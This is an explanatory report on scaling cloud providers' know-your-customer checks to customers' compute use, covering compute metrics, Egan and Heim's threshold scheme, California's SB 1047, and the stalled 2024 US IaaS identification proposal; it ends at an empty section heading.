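# Scaling cloud customer checks to the amount of compute a customer uses

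## How customer checks work and how compute is counted

Companies that build large AI models need thousands of specialised chips at once, and many rent them instead of buying them. Companies that rent out computing power, or "compute", are called compute providers. Most are cloud companies selling infrastructure as a service (IaaS), where the customer uses the machines remotely and decides what to run on them. Providers know how much each customer rents and have at least some idea who the customer is, so researchers and governments have looked to them to find out who is building advanced AI. Checking every customer closely would be expensive, and most customers rent far too little compute to build such a system. Under a tiered system, the provider would therefore make light checks when a customer signs up and closer ones once the customer's compute passes a set level, called the tier boundary.

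No country appears to have run a general scheme of this kind, so the arguments for and against it are based on proposals and on experience with older rules in export control, banking and tax.

### From account to bill

The chips are accelerators, processors built for AI workloads. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the industry uses that name for them. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the usual standard for comparison. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) counts a business as a compute provider if it lets customers use the hardware freely enough to run their own workloads. This definition excludes companies that only sell access to a finished model.

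A new customer can open an account with a name, an address and a means of payment, but these alone give access to few machines. Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of the largest cloud companies, sets default quotas for every new account, and a request for machines beyond the quota fails, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*. The starting quota for accelerators can be zero. A help page from TU Delft, a Dutch university, shows an account with a quota of zero and says that AWS usually handles a request for a higher quota in less than a working day.

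This request is the closest thing in ordinary business to a check that depends on volume. The customer states an amount for each region and can describe the intended use. AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* explains that customers ask for virtual CPUs, which are shares of the ordinary processors that sit beside the accelerators in each machine. This is an awkward unit for measuring AI compute. A quota of 192 virtual CPUs covers two older machines with eight A100 accelerators each, or one newer machine with eight B200s, and a B200 is several times as fast as an A100. Jamison (2026), in *AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant*, lists separate quotas for the main ways of renting: on demand, where the customer pays by the hour and can stop at any time; "spot", where the customer takes spare machines that AWS can reclaim; and blocks of capacity that the customer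 reserves and pays for in advance.

Customers who want a lot of chips for a long time usually sign a contract. In early 2026 they may have had little choice. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU and that the price of a one-year H100 contract had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A large contract gives the provider a reason to learn about the customer before any work starts, if only to be sure of getting paid.

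Cloud providers bill for compute in accelerator-hours. One accelerator-hour is one accelerator allocated to a customer for one hour, whether or not the chip is in use. Rental prices are quoted in the same unit, and SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* expresses its indexes in dollars per GPU-hour. Heim and colleagues point out that providers have, at a minimum, billing information and basic technical data on hardware use. It is harder to determine how precisely these records measure the compute a customer uses.

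### What a customer check consists of

Know-your-customer (KYC) is a general term, taken from banking, for duties to identify customers and assess the risk they pose. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed extending these duties to cloud companies, partly because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas an exporter can't control a chip after shipping it.

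KYC checks range from basic identification to enhanced due diligence. In basic identification, the bank or provider collects a customer's name, address and payment details at signup and verifies them. If a bank judges a customer high-risk, it also asks where the money comes from and what the account is for, and then watches the account more closely. In a tiered compute scheme, enhanced due diligence would apply to customers above the tier boundary and to any others the provider judges high-risk. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, suggests that such scrutiny might reveal a developer using much more compute than its stated project could need.

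Many customers are companies, and a company's name may give little indication of who is behind it. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. Suppose a firm in Singapore rents chips, a holding company elsewhere owns the firm, and one investor owns the holding company. The investor is the beneficial owner, and the holding company is the firm's ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain. For banks, a 2016 US rule set the ownership threshold at 25% of a company's equity and also included one person who controls the company, regardless of shareholding.

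Banks also have duties that depend on an amount. A US bank must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government in a currency transaction report, even when nothing about them looks suspicious. This is the closest parallel in banking to a compute threshold, but crossing it only requires the bank to file a report. Enhanced due diligence depends mainly on a judgement about risk, in which the amount is one factor. Proposals that make heavy compute use the trigger for closer checks therefore combine fixed thresholds with enhanced due diligence, which banks mostly keep separate, so the long record of KYC in banking is only indirect evidence about how such tiers would work.

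### Capacity and cumulative use

A cash threshold also has the advantage of a standard unit, which compute lacks. Measures of compute fall into two types, and converting between them requires extra information. A capacity measure is how much computing power a customer can use at one moment, counted in chips or in chips weighted by speed. A cumulative measure is how much computing the customer has used over a period. The difference is like that between kilowatts and kilowatt-hours of electricity.

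US export control uses a capacity measure, total processing performance (TPP). For a single chip:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026) gives the official form, which counts each multiply-accumulate step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The speed must be the "dense" speed, which excludes the gain some chips get by skipping zeros in the data.

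*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) lists the H100's dense peak as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's specifications list 1,979 trillion, but that figure assumes the chip skips zeros. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800 for one H100, or about 15.8 million for a thousand.

The formula includes bit length because a chip usually doubles its speed when the numbers are half as long, and multiplying by bit length cancels this out. The two effects no longer cancel out for every chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues list Nvidia's B300, from 2025, at 4,500 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 14,000 with 4-bit numbers, which gives 36,000 and 56,000 TPP. The higher score counts, even for a customer that does all its training at 8 or 16 bits.

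Customers with the same cumulative use can have very different capacity. If one customer rents 10,000 H100s for three days, another rents 1,000 for thirty days, and a third rents 100 for three hundred days, each is billed for 720,000 accelerator-hours. Their capacity ranges from 158 million TPP for the first customer to 1.6 million for the third. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the boundary in the US remote access rule of November 2026 as 12 million TPP. The customer with 100 chips would stay below that boundary however long the rental lasted.

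All three customers would cross a boundary of 500,000 accelerator-hours a year. The customer with 10,000 chips would cross it on the third day, and the one with 100 chips after nearly seven months. A cumulative measure needs an aggregation window, the period over which the provider adds up use before comparing it with the boundary. Here the window is a year. If it were thirty days, the customer with 100 chips would never use more than 72,000 hours, and so would never cross the boundary.

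There are reasons to prefer either capacity or cumulative use as the measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, argued in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that training the most advanced models takes large clusters of chips, and cluster size is a measure of capacity. A provider can also determine capacity from a contract before the customer has run anything. Egan and Heim want a threshold in total operations, a cumulative measure that is closer to how developers describe the size of a model's training. They add that providers could calculate total operations from the chip-hours they already bill.

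### From operations to hours and dollars

That calculation is short. Developers size a training run, the process that produces a model, by its total floating-point operations (FLOP), a single FLOP being one piece of arithmetic such as an addition. The total is:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They lose the rest while waiting for data, memory or one another. If utilisation is 40%, one H100 working for an hour performs 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.4 operations, or about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. Dividing a run's total FLOP by this figure gives the number of accelerator-hours it needs.

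Converting H100 hours into dollars requires an hourly price, and there are several to choose from. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 in mid-October 2026, based on an index of transactions at neoclouds, the newer cloud companies that specialise in accelerators. The median advertised price was $3.53. The table uses the transaction price.

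| Size of run (FLOP) | H100-hours at 40% utilisation | Time on 1,000 H100s | Rental cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | about 70,000 | 3 days | $190,000 |
| 10^24 | about 700,000 | 29 days | $1.9 million |
| 10^25 | about 7 million | 293 days | $19 million |
| 10^26 | about 70 million | 8 years | $190 million |

The costs in the last column could be far off for any particular customer. AWS charges $5.97 per H100-hour for prepaid blocks, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). At that rate, every figure in the column more than doubles. A customer renting tens of millions of hours would presumably negotiate a lower rate.

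The hours are also uncertain because the 40% utilisation is an assumption. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 9.4 million H100-hours at 30% utilisation and 5.6 million at 50%. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve the hours if utilisation stayed the same. Newer chips also reduce the hours. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the 16-bit peak speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chip grew by 68.7% a year between 2007 and 2025, doubling about every sixteen months. If a rule sets its boundary in accelerator-hours without naming a chip, customers who upgrade can do steadily more computing before they reach it. A boundary in FLOP avoids that problem, but the provider then has to estimate utilisation or use a standard figure.

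Using the table to infer a model from a bill requires caution, because a customer's hours include failed runs, small experiments and serving a finished model to users. Seven million H100-hours in a year is enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP, but a busy company might also use that many without training anything large. From the bill alone, a provider can estimate the largest run that a customer could have carried out on its machines.

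### Four views on tiers

Proposals differ on how much weight to give the amount of compute a customer uses. Egan and Heim give it the most weight. They would set a compute threshold high enough to exempt developers far from the frontier (the most capable current models), and would have the government revise it as training methods become more efficient.

Others propose that providers identify every foreign customer at signup, however little the customer rents. Heim and colleagues describe a US move in this direction under Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023. Identifying everyone is attractive because a provider would struggle to add up one customer's use across five accounts without knowing that all five belong to that customer.

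A provider could also treat volume as one signal among several, judging a large order partly by who owns the customer, where its headquarters are, and whether its use resembles training or the everyday running of a finished model. The US remote access rule already pairs TPP with the location of a customer's headquarters or ultimate parent.

Some critics would not use the amount of compute as a trigger for customer checks at all. They consider it a poor guide to danger, because someone can adapt a powerful existing model for harmful purposes with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, and would stay far below any threshold aimed at large training runs.

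## The case for checking only the heaviest users closely

The argument for checking customers by volume starts from the fact that very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% utilisation. They calculated that this would cost at least $350 million, assuming $5 per H100 per hour, and put the number of organisations training on this scale at fewer than a dozen. Prices have fallen since, but the same run would still cost about $190 million at the October 2026 price used in the table above.

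Providers can easily spot their heaviest users. In 2023, anyone who wanted more than about 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate with the provider. A large training run also needs its chips wired together in one cluster, which the provider often builds to the customer's requirements. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be far below a boundary set at the frontier and a few to be far above it, with hardly any near it. If they are right, the exact position of the boundary doesn't matter much, and a start-up or a university lab can rent chips without going through the stricter checks.

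Supporters of this view can accept that some small models may be dangerous. Egan and Heim mention existing models that need little compute and already raise concerns about biochemical weapons. But they think a threshold low enough to catch every such model would produce too much information to be useful and burden the whole industry, so they leave those models to other safeguards. They also want to avoid the costs that banks face from checking every customer, citing an industry estimate that financial-crime compliance cost $56.7 billion in the US and Canada in 2022. A scheme starting at 10^26 FLOP would involve only a few large providers and developers, who could presumably afford it.

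### Egan and Heim's scheme

When Egan and Heim wrote in October 2023, US export controls restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips remotely. Their scheme would apply to any provider with enough of the right chips for a customer to pass the threshold, mostly large cloud companies. They leave open whether to include hardware suppliers and technology companies that train models on their own machines. Including either group would probably require a new executive order. They also set aside the compute companies use to serve finished models.

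They suggested starting the threshold at the number of operations it took to train the leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. Only a handful of models would have qualified at first. They expected more models to qualify later because training compute was doubling every six to twelve months. Regular government reviews could lower the threshold as training became more efficient, or raise it if defences against misuse improved.

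In December, Heim and Egan supported the higher reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP that Executive Order 14110 had set, because it left out existing models and would cover the next generation. It would have covered nobody until someone trained a larger model, whereas the October threshold would have covered the developers then in the lead.

If a customer signs a large contract, the provider can make its checks before the customer starts. If use builds up gradually, the provider would track chip-hours and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

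The checks resemble those a bank makes when a company opens an account. Egan and Heim propose that the provider collect proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of directors and senior managers. For key personnel and every beneficial owner, it would also collect a date of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number. The provider would verify all this against official registries, ask in general terms what the compute is for, and look into anyone the customer sublets it to. Afterwards it would watch for changes, such as an order much larger than the stated project needs. It would also keep records of the customers it supplied above the threshold and those it refused.

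Providers would report high-risk customers to the government, which would define what counts as high-risk. Possible signs include a name on a sanctions list, unclear funding, owners or directors with strong ties to a country of concern, large data transfers to or from such a country, and a request for far more compute than the leading models need. Only the last sign concerns the amount of compute, so for customers over the threshold, the scheme depends mostly on who they are.

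The same information would support export controls. Exporters need a licence to send certain goods to organisations on the US government's Entity List. Egan and Heim propose that cloud providers also need a licence to supply these organisations with compute above the threshold. A provider can only obey such a rule if it knows who its customers are and who owns them. Egan and Heim opposed a ban on all Chinese customers because they feared it would take business from US companies and push China to develop its own supply. US policy has since moved beyond listed organisations with the remote access rule of November 2026.

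Egan and Heim draw their lessons on enforcement from banking. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Egan and Heim therefore want a new unit in the Commerce Department that is willing to impose serious penalties and can order a provider to stop supplying a customer.

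The basic scheme has one tier and leaves customers below the threshold unchecked. President Trump issued an executive order in 2021 telling the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of people opening accounts. Egan and Heim suggest combining that requirement with the threshold scheme, so that everyone gets light checks and customers above the threshold get thorough ones. This two-tier version appears only in their recommendations.

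### Metering use and cutting it off

Heim and Egan wrote their December comment in their own names, not for the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Heim worked. The comment further develops the contrast between renting out chips and exporting them. They argue that a buyer of exported chips can combine many small purchases into one large cluster, whereas a cloud provider can use its billing records to hold each customer to a limit, without looking at anyone's code or data. The provider can also cut a customer off at any point.

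Starting with mild rules is less risky for cloud access than for chip sales. If a serious danger appears, the government can tighten the rules and cloud providers can act on them quickly, whereas nobody can recall a chip sold under a mild rule. The case for setting a high compute threshold for close checks therefore rests partly on being able to lower it in time.

However, cutting off access doesn't undo work the customer has already finished. If a provider stops a training run near its end, the customer may already have copied a partly trained model elsewhere. This is why the warnings at 50% and 80% matter, but they help only if the provider starts its checks when they go off.

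### A compute trigger in a California bill

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, contained a similar trigger. Legislators passed it in August 2024, but it never became law. Most of the bill concerned developers, but one section set duties for anyone operating a "computing cluster". Those duties applied when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", whether or not the customer was training anything. A covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A model made by further training a covered model also counted if that training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost at least $10 million.

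The operator then had to do the following:

- obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, email address and telephone number
- record the means and source of payment, including card, account or cryptocurrency wallet details
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- confirm the information and repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale
- log the customer's internet addresses and the time of each access
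- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

The version of the bill summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* required operators to recheck customers once a year and ask whether they meant to "deploy" a covered model. Amendments in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) changed "deploy" to "train", required a new check before each use, and removed a phrase that had tied the shutdown duty to emergencies. The final text required operators to be able to shut a customer down, but that section did not specify when they should do so.

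The bill was stricter than Egan and Heim's proposal about payment records but much looser about ownership. Operators didn't have to identify beneficial owners, and they could accept company contact details from a corporate customer instead of a person's name. A front company with a working bank account could probably have met every requirement. The customer-check section also didn't require operators to refuse anyone, or to report a customer unless the Attorney General asked. The maximum penalty for a first violation was $50,000, one two-thousandth of the cost of the cheapest new model the bill covered.

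The definitions also had gaps. A computing cluster had to be capable of 10^20 operations per second, but the California Legislature did not specify a bit length. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s at their dense 16-bit rate, or about half as many at 8 bits. The 48,000 H100s in Heim and Egan's example would be too few at either bit length, although they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two months.

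The $100 million condition is similarly sensitive to the price assumed. Training with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, a developer would need about 35 million H100-hours for a run of 10^26 FLOP. That would cost about $96 million at the October 2026 transaction price, but about $124 million at the median advertised price. The bill referred to average market prices and left the developer to make a reasonable assessment. An operator deciding whether a customer had crossed the threshold would have needed to make the same estimate. A state agency could have revised the compute figure starting in 2027, but changing the cost figure would have required new legislation, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted of the same arrangement in its amendments.

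Gavin Newsom (2024), California's governor, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict rules to large models even for basic tasks, without considering where they were used or how sensitive the data was. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

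These are objections to compute thresholds in general, and Newsom raised none to the customer checks in particular. The veto is also weaker evidence against thresholds than it may seem, because a year later he signed a narrower successor, SB 53, with the same threshold. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The duties listed in that paper fall only on developers, not on compute providers, so California appears to have dropped the customer checks.

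### Refusing unverified customers

A stricter version comes from people who want governments to be able to halt frontier training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", controls on chips and data centres that would stop anyone from training above an agreed limit. As part of this, providers would have to check their customers, refuse compute above the threshold to any unverified user, log all use under a verified identity and report suspicious activity. Customers would have to document their project and show that they comply with safety rules. Penalties could include criminal prosecution.

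Egan and Heim, like Al Ramiah and colleagues, would cut off a customer who fails to complete the checks. The proposals differ mainly in how they treat a customer who proves its identity. Egan and Heim would let that customer carry on unless it was subject to some other restriction. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let governments tie the checks to a licence, so that the customer also needed approval and verification alone wouldn't be enough during a pause.

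They accept that compute is an indirect measure of risk, but they prefer it to tests of a model's abilities because a regulator can measure it before the model exists, and because tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. They would still use tests to adjust the threshold. If a new model matched the performance of earlier ones with less compute, an expert panel could lower the threshold.

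### Whether large use is the right trigger

If every frontier training run takes more than some amount of compute, a provider can rule out frontier training by any customer who has used less, as long as that customer isn't also renting elsewhere or under another name. Using more than that amount doesn't prove that a customer is training a frontier model.

A customer's total compute use includes experiments and serving finished models as well as training. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total use may be two to four times what the training run takes. On that estimate, a customer who crosses 10^26 FLOP may have used only 2.5 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model. Heim and Egan call total use a "first filter" for this reason.

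The harm from wrongly flagging a customer as training a frontier model depends on what happens when the customer crosses the compute threshold. If crossing it only leads to a check, a false alarm does little harm, since a company with a nine-figure compute bill has already given most of the same documents to its bank. If the provider has to refuse service until a government approves the customer, a false alarm could shut down a business that was only using the compute to answer its users' questions. Heavy use is probably a good enough sign of frontier training for Egan and Heim's purpose, but it is a much less reliable basis for requiring a licence, unless the provider can also tell training from other work.

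The concern that these checks would miss some developers is harder to dismiss. Customer checks alone would miss developers that train on their own chips, including several of the largest cloud companies, which also use their compute in-house. SB 1047 dealt with this by placing separate duties on developers wherever they got their compute. The threshold for close checks also has to stay below the amount of compute that frontier training takes. If developers learn to train leading models with less, a fixed threshold will exempt the customers it was meant to catch.

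Egan and Heim predicted the gap between heavy and light users in 2023. They inferred it from the cost of training and the small number of frontier developers, not from any provider's records. Cheaper compute would tend to fill the gap with customers, and the position of the boundary would then matter more than they suggest.

Closer checks may also tell a provider little. Fewer than a dozen organisations train at the frontier, and providers already know most of them. Anthropic has a strategic partnership with AWS, so AWS would probably learn little by asking for its certificate of incorporation. To the complaint that checks would duplicate normal business practice, Heim and Egan answer that some companies do only what the law requires, and that a common scheme would give the government consistent reports. This is a fair answer, but it supports reporting more than it supports closer checks.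 The checks are most useful when a very large customer turns out to be someone unexpected, such as a front for a listed company. To discover this, the provider has to find out who owns the customer, which SB 1047 did not require.

Volume is a particularly poor guide for enforcing the Entity List. A listed company is a concern because of who it is, and a provider that checks only the heaviest users won't know that it has a listed customer renting 500 chips. Heim and Egan think a small number of chips would give China little that it lacks at home. But they worry that many small rentals together could hide a divided training run or free up Chinese chips for larger jobs. They therefore want the Commerce Department to collect figures every six months on how much compute providers are contracting to each region. To compile those figures, a provider has to know where its small customers are, and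 an unverified billing address is weak evidence of that.

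## The case for identifying every foreign customer at signup

One argument for identifying every foreign customer at signup is that a provider needs to know who its customers are to measure how much compute each one uses. Providers record compute by account, and one customer can have several accounts. Suppose a provider starts closer checks at 500,000 accelerator-hours a year, and a customer spreads 900,000 hours evenly over three accounts in three names. Each account uses 300,000 hours, so none of them triggers the checks. The provider can add the three together only if it already knows who is behind them, and it won't know that if it waits for an account to reach the threshold before asking.

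The other argument for early identification is that many cyberattacks need very little compute. A server that sends phishing emails or relays commands to hacked machines can run on one ordinary processor, so no threshold in accelerator-hours would catch it. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security cited the threat of cyberattacks to justify a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal described foreign attackers who rent American cloud machines, use them to spy or steal data, and quickly move to new ones. Some rent through foreign resellers, who may keep no record of their customers' identities.

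These arguments call for different kinds of identification. A provider only has to recognise that several accounts belong to one customer to add up that customer's use, but it needs a real name and address to help investigators trace an attacker, who has good reason to give false ones.

### Two executive orders

President Trump's 2021 order on verifying cloud customers, Executive Order 13984, applied only to foreign customers. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) connects the order with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russia-linked operators got into US government networks, partly by hijacking Microsoft's managed cloud services. Checks at signup would do little to stop an intruder who takes over a service someone else already runs, so SolarWinds is a poor example of what the order could prevent.

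The department asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21. According to Allison and Triolo, the effort stalled early in the Biden administration because of industry opposition. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 revived it with two additions. Providers would have to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models, and foreign resellers of US cloud services would have to verify their own customers.

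Both orders rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions, and both concern foreign threats. The proposal therefore covered only foreign customers. A cloud provider could have rented an American company enough chips for a frontier training run after checking only that the company was American, and nobody would have had to report the run under this rule. Egan and Heim's scheme does not exempt American customers.

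### What a provider would have to collect

Each provider would have to write a Customer Identification Program, its own procedure for collecting, verifying and storing customers' details. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have to obtain at least the following:

- the customer's full legal name, or every name under which a business operates
- a street address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
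- for a company, the jurisdiction whose law governs it and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with the time of each access.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted the same details for foreign beneficial owners. These included anyone who met the 25% ownership threshold used in the rule for banks or had "substantial control" over the customer. The provider could use documents, other methods or both, but had to form a reasonable belief about who each person was. If it couldn't, its procedures had to set out when to refuse, restrict, monitor or close the account. The provider would keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. The department left out national identification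 numbers because the 2021 comments had persuaded it that verifying them would be too burdensome. Egan and Heim would collect these numbers, but only from customers above their threshold.

A provider would have to ask every customer to find out which were foreign. An American customer would then be exempt from verification if all its beneficial owners were also American. But a Delaware company owned entirely by foreign investors could also escape verification. If five of them each own 20% and leave control to a manager living in the United States, no investor reaches the 25% threshold for beneficial ownership, and the manager counts as a US person.

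American resellers would count as providers. A foreign reseller would need an identification programme of the same standard. If it failed to correct a problem, its US supplier would have to drop it within 30 days of learning of that failure. The Commerce Secretary could also order providers to refuse or restrict accounts for a foreign person with a record of attacks, or for customers in a country where many attackers obtain US cloud services.

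The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a large compute contract, that is far more than the $50,000 maximum for a first violation under California's SB 1047.

### Where the amount of compute mattered

The duty to identify customers applied however little compute a customer used. The department's definition of IaaS covered free trials, small virtual servers, and services such as proxies and content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to their readers. A student in another country trying a free server would have had to give the same minimum details as a company renting 10,000 H100s. Providers could adjust their procedures to the risks of their services and customers, so they could presumably have checked large orders more closely, but the proposal did not require this.

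The amount of compute a customer used mattered under the duty to report training runs. A provider would have had 15 days to report a transaction once it knew that it involved a foreign person and had resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability that these things were true, so a provider couldn't protect itself by not asking. The phrase "could result" is also broad, and might cover a foreign customer who rented 48,000 H100s for two months, whatever the customer said they were for.

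The report would contain the customer's details, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of accelerator. It would also describe how the customer protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and any serious breaches in the previous four years. Allison and Triolo expect providers to rely on customers for information such as past breaches.

The department planned to define reportable models in later rules, possibly with a compute threshold like the one in Executive Order 14110. In one of the proposal's examples, an American company that invested in a foreign developer partly through cloud credits would have to report if it had reason to believe the developer would use the credits to train such a model. In another, a training run that did not at first meet the technical conditions would become reportable if a change of plan made it meet them.

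Under the proposal, a large run therefore meant paperwork for the provider, much as a large cash deposit does for a US bank. The provider did not have to investigate the customer more closely or wait for approval.

### An exemption for fighting abuse

A provider could get an exemption from the identification duty if it persuaded the Commerce Secretary that it deterred abuse well by other means. It would need an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, with procedures for spotting and responding to warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. A board or senior manager would have to approve the programme. The Secretary would also consider whether the provider helped law enforcement and joined other companies in analysing attacks. The Secretary could revoke the exemption at any time.

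This exemption is hard to reconcile with the argument that identity has to come first. The department thought four large providers dominated the market, and those providers would probably have been among the best placed to qualify. If all four had qualified, most foreign customers might never have gone through the new identification checks. The exempt companies would still have had to report training runs, using whatever they knew about their customers from ordinary business.

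### Objections in the 2024 comments

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024. The department appears never to have answered the comments in a final rule, so its answers are those it gave in the proposal to similar complaints from 2021.

Several commenters thought the rule too broad. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the i2Coalition, a trade group for cloud, web-hosting and domain-name companies, most of them small or medium-sized, called the proposal "sweeping" and asked the department to reconsider. The Consumer Choice Center, in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), objected to imposing the checks on every IaaS provider and warned of harm to online speech. BSA, a software trade association, wanted a rule aimed more narrowly at foreign ownership, according to Friedman (2024) in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address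 Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*.

The department chose this breadth deliberately because attackers can use many kinds of cloud service. It considered exempting small providers but decided that attackers could use even these to threaten the wider network. It did offer to let resellers adopt their supplier's identification programme. Covering small providers is reasonable if the aim is to stop attackers, who would move to whichever companies were exempt. But the risk of such attacks is a weak reason to identify a small web host's customers when searching for people training large models.

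Other commenters doubted that the checks would work. Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, reported that Microsoft wanted to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements". The Institute for Security and Technology, in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), saw more potential in the deterrence programmes and asked the department to specify their minimum contents, give companies time to set them up, and provide due process before revoking an exemption.

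The department had heard in 2021 that skilled attackers would get round identity checks, and it mentioned this objection without offering evidence against it. It responded by giving providers flexibility over their methods, requiring them to update their programmes every year, and offering the deterrence route. It estimated the cost at between $270,000 and $172 million a year, but said it lacked the data to calculate the benefits. It therefore remained unclear whether signup checks would stop many attackers.

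The Global Network Initiative, an alliance that includes technology companies and human-rights groups, objected on privacy grounds. Its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* warned that large stores of customer data would attract hackers and government demands. The proposal would have let only employees who needed the records access them, and would have required encryption or similar protection. Those measures might reduce theft, but they wouldn't address the concern about government demands, because one stated purpose of the rule was to make law enforcement requests easier.

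ITIF, a technology think tank, shared the aim of stopping foreign attackers but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the measures would make US cloud companies less competitive. Allison and Triolo also expected resistance from allies. A group of French AI experts had warned President Macron that reports on training runs threatened trade secrets and could reinforce American dominance.

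The department's main concession here was to exclude foreign subsidiaries of US providers from the definition of a provider. This may have created a loophole, unless a subsidiary counted as a foreign reseller. The Secretary would have had to consider the effect on competition before ordering providers to cut off a person or country, but that safeguard did not apply to routine identification.

Some business critics accepted the rule's purpose. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) acknowledged the national security concerns and presented its objections as suggested improvements.

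### A proposal that never took effect

Allison and Triolo reported that officials were aiming for final rules by the end of 2024, but none appear to have been issued. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. As of December 2026 there is no sign of a formal withdrawal, so the proposal is probably still formally pending, though the department shows no sign of finishing it.

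Part of its legal basis is also gone, because President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. That removed the instruction to require training-run reports and checks by foreign resellers. The duty to identify foreign customers came from his own 2021 order, which the revocation didn't affect.

The remote access rule of November 2026 is a separate export control. According to Morrison Foerster, a company needs a licence under the rule to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide compute above the limit to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in certain countries. A data centre can't work out how much of its capacity counts towards the limit until it knows where its customers and their parent companies are based.

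### Basic checks for all and closer checks for a few

Supporters of volume thresholds and of signup checks could both accept something like Egan and Heim's two-tier system, which combines basic identification for every customer with enhanced due diligence above a compute threshold. The 2024 proposal would have required basic identification for foreign customers, but the only requirement it added for the largest users was the training-run report.

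If providers identified every foreign customer at signup, people who favour a high threshold would lose its main attraction, which is that most customers don't have to identify themselves. Start-ups, students and users of free trials would have to provide details, and providers would have to store them securely. Raising the tier boundary would not reduce the number of these records.

People who want customers identified at signup would have to accept shallow checks on small customers. An attacker who needs one cheap server could pass with a plausible name and a working card. The lower tier would also be weaker than the 2024 proposal if providers asked about beneficial owners only above the boundary. An investor could then divide a large project among three companies they own, and the provider would correctly identify all three without learning that they share an owner.

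Providers could instead ask every company to name its owners at signup, and verify the names once the combined use of companies with the same declared owner crossed the boundary. This would let providers add up the use of customers who answer honestly, but it would miss an investor who gave a false owner for each company and kept the use of all three below the boundary.

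## The case for combining volume with ownership, location and workload

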